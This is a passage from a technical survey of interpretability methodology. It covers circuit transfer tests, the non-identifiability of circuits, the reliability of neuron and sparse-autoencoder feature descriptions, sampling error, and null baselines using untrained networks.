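| Discovery method | EAP-IG, always 5% of connections | ACDC, about 3% to 31% of connections |
| Main transfer score | Normalised logit difference | Share of right answers |
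| Circuits per dataset | One | Three |

What changed in the prompts probably matters most. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps the copying rule and the layout the same, so a model is unlikely to switch mechanisms. But asking about the eighth object in a list may require a different way of finding it than asking about the first.

The scores also differ in sensitivity. Suppose that on every prompt the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 in the full model, by 1 in the circuit and by 0 in a fully ablated model. The circuit's accuracy is 100%, but its normalised faithfulness is only 25%. Some of the failures that Rai and colleagues counted might disappear if they scored only accuracy.

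One-way transfer occurred in both studies, but the researchers interpreted it differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer-word bands were right on 92% of prompts from the two common-word bands, but accuracy was only 72% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. Size can't explain the one-way results for entity binding, where every circuit in a model had the same number of connections.

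The choice of algorithm probably isn't the whole explanation either. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on others. But Rai and colleagues set their failure threshold by resampling only the test prompts, so it doesn't account for how much a circuit might change if EAP-IG were run again on new prompts from the same variant. For copying, running ACDC again changed the connections but barely affected accuracy, though the same may not be true of entity binding.

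The studies are therefore compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues claim only that different connections aren't enough to show different mechanisms, so some differences between circuits could still be more than superficial. Applying both procedures to the same variants, repeating circuit discovery and computing both scores, would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from method.

### What a transfer test can show

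If a circuit passes a transfer test, its connections are enough to reproduce the model's performance on the new data, at least by the chosen score and under the chosen ablation. Finding a second circuit on that data is therefore not evidence of a second mechanism. But passing doesn't show that the model has only one mechanism, since the circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding passed on both tasks.

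Passing the test also doesn't show that the circuit's parts do the same thing in both cases. The indirect-object circuit gave the right answers on prompts that repeated both names only because the ablation had removed a competing signal. Both 2026 studies also treated a connection as the same at every position in the prompt, so a circuit can transfer even if the model uses a connection at the third word on one dataset and at the eighth word on another.

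A circuit may also pass validation because it contains parts that the model needs for many tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models and found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more within a task.

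A circuit that fails on new data lacks something the model needs there. This could be a separate mechanism, a few extra parts added to a shared one, or a connection that the discovery algorithm happened to leave out. Repeating the discovery on fresh prompts from the original dataset helps to rule out the last possibility, because if the algorithm were leaving out needed connections by chance, circuits from the same dataset should also fail on each other's prompts. Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in one, but two circuits can fail both ways and still overlap considerably. In the seven pairs that did so, the overlap was 0.30 to 0.48, compared with only 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same dataset.

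### Families of prompts

Even when two circuits use the same heads, those heads may receive different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt in the indirect-object task. The method works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer, looking for the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. Each signal is the part of one component's output that lies along a single direction the head is sensitive to. Two prompts' circuits count as similar if they share both connections and signals.

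In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families by name order. If John is the giver and "Mary" is the right answer, one family came from sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and the other from sentences that begin "When John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, the families depended on the template's wording instead. Researchers who grouped prompts by name order because that worked for GPT-2 would have missed the main division in Pythia.

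One of GPT-2's name mover heads appeared in both families but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four other heads marked it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover used that signal. When the right name came first, that signal didn't help, and the name mover relied on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a statistical check, so these interpretations are tentative.

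The transfer results for GPT-2 partly support this division. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the circuit for sentences with the right name first scored 0.52 on sentences with the right name second, while the circuit for those sentences scored 0.85. In the other direction, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.59. The families differ enough to affect a circuit's performance, but one circuit can largely cover both.

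The number of families also depends on how similar two circuits must be to be placed in the same family. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number. For each group, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by importance, then measured the correlation between each pair of rankings. With a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the 64 groups formed about five families. With a cutoff of 0.4 they formed one, and as the cutoff approached 1, every group became its own family.

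The families at 0.6 did correspond to differences in behaviour. Problems with the longer number first fell into different families from problems with the longer number second, and the model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. A division into families is more convincing if it also predicts something that researchers didn't use to create it.

### Many explanations of one network

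The same dataset can yield different circuits, because the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. This is a failure of identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured its extent in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

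The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing which of its activations count as "off" and which as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron computes OR. If 0 and 1 both count as "off", it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable as long as it is consistent with the rest of the circuit. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

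Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

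There are probably fewer meaningfully different explanations than these counts suggest. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may differ only in parts that do nothing useful. XOR also has just four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there is little data to distinguish the explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

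There is some evidence that a model can have more than one circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two subgraphs of a language model that both identified indirect objects with perfect accuracy but overlapped by only 4.1%. Showing that the model itself uses both is harder. A search can assemble a working circuit by choosing what to ablate, as Drori's absurd "is" and "when" task showed, so one or both of these subgraphs may do something that the intact model doesn't.

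Bayat Makou and colleagues face the same uncertainty about their 75 copying circuits. Their results show that circuit discovery is unstable and that many different subgraphs work equally well, but not that the model has several independent pathways for copying. Researchers could test for independent pathways by ablating the circuits in combination.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that if the aim is to predict or control a model's behaviour, several incompatible explanations may be acceptable, as long as each achieves that aim. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Researchers who claim to have found *the* mechanism must also give evidence against the alternatives that fit the same data.

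## Testing descriptions of neurons and features on other text

Circuit studies often rely on smaller claims of the form "this neuron represents X". A neuron is usually one hidden unit of an MLP, and its activation is a single number for each token. Researchers make the same kind of claim about features, the patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) outlines the standard way to produce and check such a description:

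1. Run the model on a large collection of text and gather passages that activate the neuron or feature, typically the ones that activate it most.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the judge, and ask it to predict activations on new text.

One common score is the share of passages on which the judge is right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

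score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the neuron fires on passage m and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction.

This score can be high even when the description misses many of the neuron's firings. Suppose a neuron fires on 40 of 200 passages. The judge picks out 30 passages that match the description, and the neuron fires on 24 of them. The judge correctly predicts whether the neuron fires on 178 passages, or 89%. The description's precision, the share of matching passages on which the neuron fires, is 24/30, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers, is 24/40, or 60%.

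A neuron's description depends on which text is searched for the passages that activate it most. If a neuron fires on both recipes and court rulings, its top passages in a legal archive will all be about court rulings, and the description will leave out recipes. It will still score well if the test passages come from the same archive.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the model's final layer and called each number a neuron. For neuron 221, the sentences with the highest activations depended on the dataset:

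| Dataset | Sentences | What the top examples had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a walkie-talkie |

A researcher with only one of these datasets could have reached a confident but wrong description.

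To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset of 203,736 random Wikipedia sentences. Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, with two people judging each list. Some lists contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 numbers. The rest contained random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which lists these were.

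| Type of list | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron was a natural unit of the model.

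Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are often close neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

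Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend ran the same way in all four datasets for only about 1.6% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

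These results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons. The numbers in BERT's final layer belong to its residual stream, where there is no obvious reason for a single coordinate to be more meaningful than a mixture of several. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so there is more reason to study these units individually. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also argues that MLP neurons which promote one particular next token may avoid the illusion. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two parts of a large, mixed text collection, but the study did not examine weaker activations.

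### Descriptions of learned features

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists these changing explanations among the reasons that researchers moved from neurons to learned features. But feature descriptions can be unreliable too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports an inspection of 200 random features from one sparse autoencoder, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The top passages for 155 of them showed no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia, a public database, had accurate descriptions for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even of untrained networks, so a plausible description isn't enough either.

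Some evidence suggests that features can work on unfamiliar data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, responded appropriately to images even though they were learned only from text. The paper describes this evidence as very preliminary.

Features may also differ less from neurons than researchers assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using features that are mostly inactive. Many of these features closely tracked a single neuron, and the neurons' top activations were about as interpretable as the features' activations.

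### Goodfire's study of neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron's two poles can have different jobs. A 2023 OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used an older model and weaker tools. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations and on what they count as one job.

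The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), has more detailed tests. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest.

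AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. Tigges and colleagues then gave the description to a judge model:

| Test | The judge's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's activation on each token | The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
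| Input synthesis | Write text that makes the neuron fire | It fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

They also tested mode classification, since a good description of a neuron with several modes should help to tell them apart.

A description can score well on the detection test without being precise, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado. The description "US states" would also separate Colorado passages from most random text, so a harder test would include passages about Utah. False positives are also a problem when a neuron fires rarely. If it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly flags.

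The simulation test is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. But the 73% applies to strong activations and is a share of only the repairable damage. Input synthesis shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron, but a neuron with two modes could pass this test even if its description mentioned only one.

Tigges and colleagues also included random-direction baselines, the control that revealed the BERT illusion. But the main scores in the table cover only neurons, so we can't tell from them how much easier neurons are to describe than random directions.

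The case for concentrating on strong activations rests on an ablation in which setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This may not hold for every network, since in some image models the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's effect, and weaker ones often come from very different inputs.

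inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the 92.2% leaves out an expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai ranked that expert's neurons with the others, the model needed about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, up from 7.8%. Across 23 models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron has a short description, an explanation of one prediction could therefore involve a great many of them.

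### What a neuron adds to the output

A description based only on what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but on both the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John.

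An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. This neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w. A list of its highest activations would therefore miss the cases where it promotes "John".

Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' output vectors into words and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Some of this consistency is built in, because a neuron can only push the residual stream back and forth along one line. But the design doesn't guarantee that the line will correspond to a concept people recognise, so the low rate is still evidence for studying neurons. The low rate doesn't show that each neuron fires for only one reason, and a description such as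 "adds John" would be incomplete because it wouldn't predict when the neuron fires.

Cammarata found a similar case in a neuron associated with the *Titanic*. It seemed to have several unrelated functions, but it often detected that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### Which text to test on

Four days after Goodfire published its study, a LessWrong user objected that the conclusions depend on which prompts and documents the researchers sampled. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour that nobody expected. A description that works on ordinary text may be no help with such behaviour. The post suggests testing on:

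- prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- unusual tokens or sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post calls for these tests but reports no failures, so it is a reason to limit Goodfire's conclusions, not to reject them. The concern is still justified because a sample can easily miss a rare mode. If a second mode accounts for 1% of a neuron's firings, a random sample of 50 firings will miss it about 60% of the time. A list of top activations might never include the second mode if its activations are weaker. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Input synthesis tests text outside the original corpus, but the judge writes that text from the description, so this test is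 unlikely to reveal a use that the description omits.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses which tokens each expert processes. inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens routed to them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

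In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These tests provide some useful evidence beyond ordinary text, although researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the models.

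### What a description must pass

A description needs four kinds of test, because each can expose a different error.

To test whether a neuron fires where its description predicts, researchers should collect passages that match the description from several sources, including ones they didn't use to write it. If the neuron fails to fire on many of these passages, the description has low precision and is too broad.

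A description should also be tested on text where the neuron or feature should not fire. This should include near misses, such as passages about Utah for a Colorado neuron, as well as unrelated and unusual text. If the neuron fires on these passages, the description is too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a neuron fires on "all and only" the texts that refer to a concept. A neuron can pass one half of this test and fail the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature may rarely fire on unfamiliar inputs outside its concept and still detect the concept poorly on familiar data.

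Test passages should cover strong, moderate and weak activations of both signs. The weaker activations of Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron include stories of other voyages and steam engines, so "the *Titanic*" describes only part of its range. Researchers can leave out the weak activations if ablating them has little effect, but they should then say that the description covers only strong activations.

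Ablating a neuron or changing its activation should alter the model's output as the neuron's description predicts. Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating descriptions, also measures causal effect separately, because a description chosen to fit a neuron's highest activations may not explain how the neuron affects the output.

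## Sampling error, null baselines and untrained networks

Researchers estimate a circuit, like a description of a neuron, from a sample of text. Other prompts could have produced a different circuit, so they need to know how much their result varies between samples. They also need to know whether their method would report a mechanism where none exists, which they can test with a null baseline such as an untrained network.

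### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks (indirect objects, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, and on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured how much the circuits overlapped (the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them) and circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model give different answers.

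The subject-verb prompts have no paraphrased versions, so the overall averages cover different sets of tasks. The last two columns leave out the subject-verb task to make the comparison fair.

| What changed | Overlap, all tasks | Overlap, without subject-verb agreement | Circuit error, without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
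| Paraphrased prompts | – | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so each circuit depends on fewer distinct prompts. But for indirect objects in Llama 3.2 1B, circuit error was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets, which suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way.

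Some of the circuits were also very small. In a separate comparison of settings, the indirect-object circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. If two six-connection circuits differ by one connection each, their overlap is only 5/7, or 0.71. The low overlap for Llama therefore partly reflects circuits that explained the model poorly.

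Circuits vary between samples because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the average. If a connection has an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average over 100 prompts is 1/√100, or 0.1. That is fairly precise, but a discovery algorithm keeps only connections with effects above a cutoff, so a connection whose true effect is close to the cutoff may be in the circuit for one sample but not the next.

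The algorithm's settings also affect which circuit it finds. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and which replacement activations it used gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Their circuit errors were almost the same, at 20% and 19%. Across 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared at least once. Only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's list of frequencies, although its text gives the number as seven.

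Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this standard. Better estimates can reduce instability, so instability doesn't prove that several explanations would still fit with unlimited data.

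*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes one such improvement, called CEAP. Both EAP-IG and CEAP move from an altered input to the original in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 2, then by 0.1 while the gradient is 10. CEAP gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, which is the actual effect on the score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 6, which gives 6. On samples of 1,000 prompts from a single template, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

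Better scoring didn't remove the differences between templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap between them. Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms, as the copying experiments showed. But the study also describes a case in which a circuit found on one prompt was used to encourage a plural verb on another, and it encouraged a singular verb instead. Méloux and colleagues could have missed such differences because they averaged each connection's score over a whole dataset and didn't paraphrase this task.

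### New names and new templates

A small test of GPT-2, posted on a forum in August 2026, shows why the number of prompts can be misleading. It used sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to ___ Park. John gave a drink to". One version filled the blank with "Mary", so both names occurred twice, and the other used a neutral word such as "Cedar". Combining eight templates with 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of sentences.

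Repeating Mary's name lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the 128 results are independent, the standard error is 0.84/√128, or about 0.074, and the t-statistic is 0.23/0.074, or about 3.1. By convention, a value above roughly 2 is statistically significant, meaning that a result this large would be unlikely if the true effect were zero.

But results from the same template may resemble each other, because the wording affects the model in the same way whichever names are in it. If n results come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective sample size is

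n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The post doesn't report this correlation. If it were 0.2, the effective sample size would be 128 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 32. The standard error would double to about 0.15, and t would fall to about 1.5, which is no longer significant. Two other statistical tests in the post agree with the first, but they also treat the pairs as independent, so they don't address this problem.

Under the same assumption, we can compare ways of collecting more data:

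| Templates | Name pairs per template | Sentence pairs | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| 8 | 32 | 256 | 36 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 64 |

Doubling the number of templates doubles the effective sample size, while doubling the number of names adds only about four. Adding names alone could never raise it above 40. Adding templates also makes the result more likely to apply to other wording.

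A detectable effect may still be too small to refute an algorithm. With a million independent pairs, a drop of 0.01 would be highly significant but would hardly ever change the model's answer. Researchers should compare the result with the algorithm's prediction as well as with zero.

When both names repeat, the three-step algorithm gives no way to choose between them, so the logit difference should fall to about zero. On Wang and colleagues' prompts that would be a drop of about 3.5, but the observed drop was 0.23. Even with the assumed correlation and only eight templates, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about −0.12 to 0.58. The data therefore don't show whether the extra "Mary" has any effect, but they are strong evidence that the model doesn't simply remove every repeated name.

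The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary", giving the earlier mention more than half of their attention on average. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Wang and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they repeated Mary's name in a separate sentence about her. The effect of repeating a name seems to depend on how the name is repeated, which is another reason to use more templates.

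### The dead salmon and multiple comparisons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues use this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to argue that interpretability has a similar problem with false discoveries.

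The analysis of the salmon hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. A scan measures many small regions, and testing each one separately is likely to produce some positive results by chance. Likewise, if none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections mattered and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 would still look significant.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below about 0.0000015, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect. Other, less strict corrections limit the expected share of discoveries that are false.

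Another safeguard is held-out data. The best of 1,000 useless components will typically score about three standard errors above average by luck. If researchers choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another, its apparent advantage should disappear. The second test also needs no correction for the other 999 components, because it involves only one. Researchers lose this protection if they use the held-out results to revise the circuit and then report its score on the same prompts.

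These safeguards don't rule out every false discovery. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Without a correction, some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative, though a correction would probably remove these weak correlations. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

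A probe can succeed on an untrained network because the network's activations still depend on the words in the text. If "terrible" always has the same random vector, some trace of that vector can remain in the later layers, and a probe can learn to link it with bad reviews. The pattern is real, so it also appears in new sentences, but the network did not learn it.

### Testing against an untrained network

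Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a finding with the results of the same method on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. If researchers build B such networks, the p-value is

(1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of a model and applies a Bonferroni correction would need at least 239 null networks to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

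They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 null networks for each:

- For positive and negative film reviews, probes did better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the token vectors that enter Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but much of the information was present before the first layer.

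The result for film reviews shows that guessing was the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT had learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over random networks increased in later layers and a more sensitive test might detect it.

The choice of null baseline determines what a positive result means. *Interpretability As A Science*, a blog essay, makes the point with apples, which may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruit. Several baselines are possible for a network:

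| Null baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Whether the architecture and the text are enough to produce the result |
| Keep the initial token vectors but randomise the layers | Whether the information was there before the first layer |
| Randomise one part of the network | Whether the result depends on what that part learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | Whether individual neurons matter more than mixtures of them |
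| Shuffle the labels | Whether the method finds patterns in meaningless labels |
| Use a partly trained version | Whether the result appears only as the model learns the task |

Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random circuits from the same trained network, which tests whether a circuit stands out from other parts of that network. A fully random network can't do the task at all, so it may be too easy a baseline for a circuit to beat.

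Some researchers would rather fix these failures with better methods than with more statistics, but Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical. Judging explanations by their practical usefulness carries the same risk, because a method can do well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its explanation. Méloux and colleagues don't ask exploratory studies to meet these standards, since those studies are meant to generate hypotheses. Meeting the standards often takes little extra computation, as several of the baselines need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model.

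### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders have done surprisingly well on random models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained Pythia models with versions from before training and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations.

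A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then received passages with some tokens highlighted and judged, from the description, whether the highlighting was correct. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at many layers, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

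One likely reason is that simple features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features from the random models tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests they were more abstract. A description such as "fires on the word *river*" can get a high score without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, and conclude only that the average description score can't show this difference.

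Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only a limited distance from random starting points. On the models they tested, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, these versions came close to fully trained autoencoders:

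| Measure | Fully trained | With random or restricted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted decoder is only partly random, because it can still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, but moving it as far as the limit allows can raise its similarity to that feature from about 0 to about 0.6. The versions with a fixed encoder or decoder are cleaner baselines, although the other half of the autoencoder still learns.

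Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

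### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Measuring how much a circuit varies doesn't limit how much it could change on a dataset nobody has tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt with a fixed probability, which was 95% for the indirect-object task.
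2. Run the discovery algorithm on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each connection is in the circuit.
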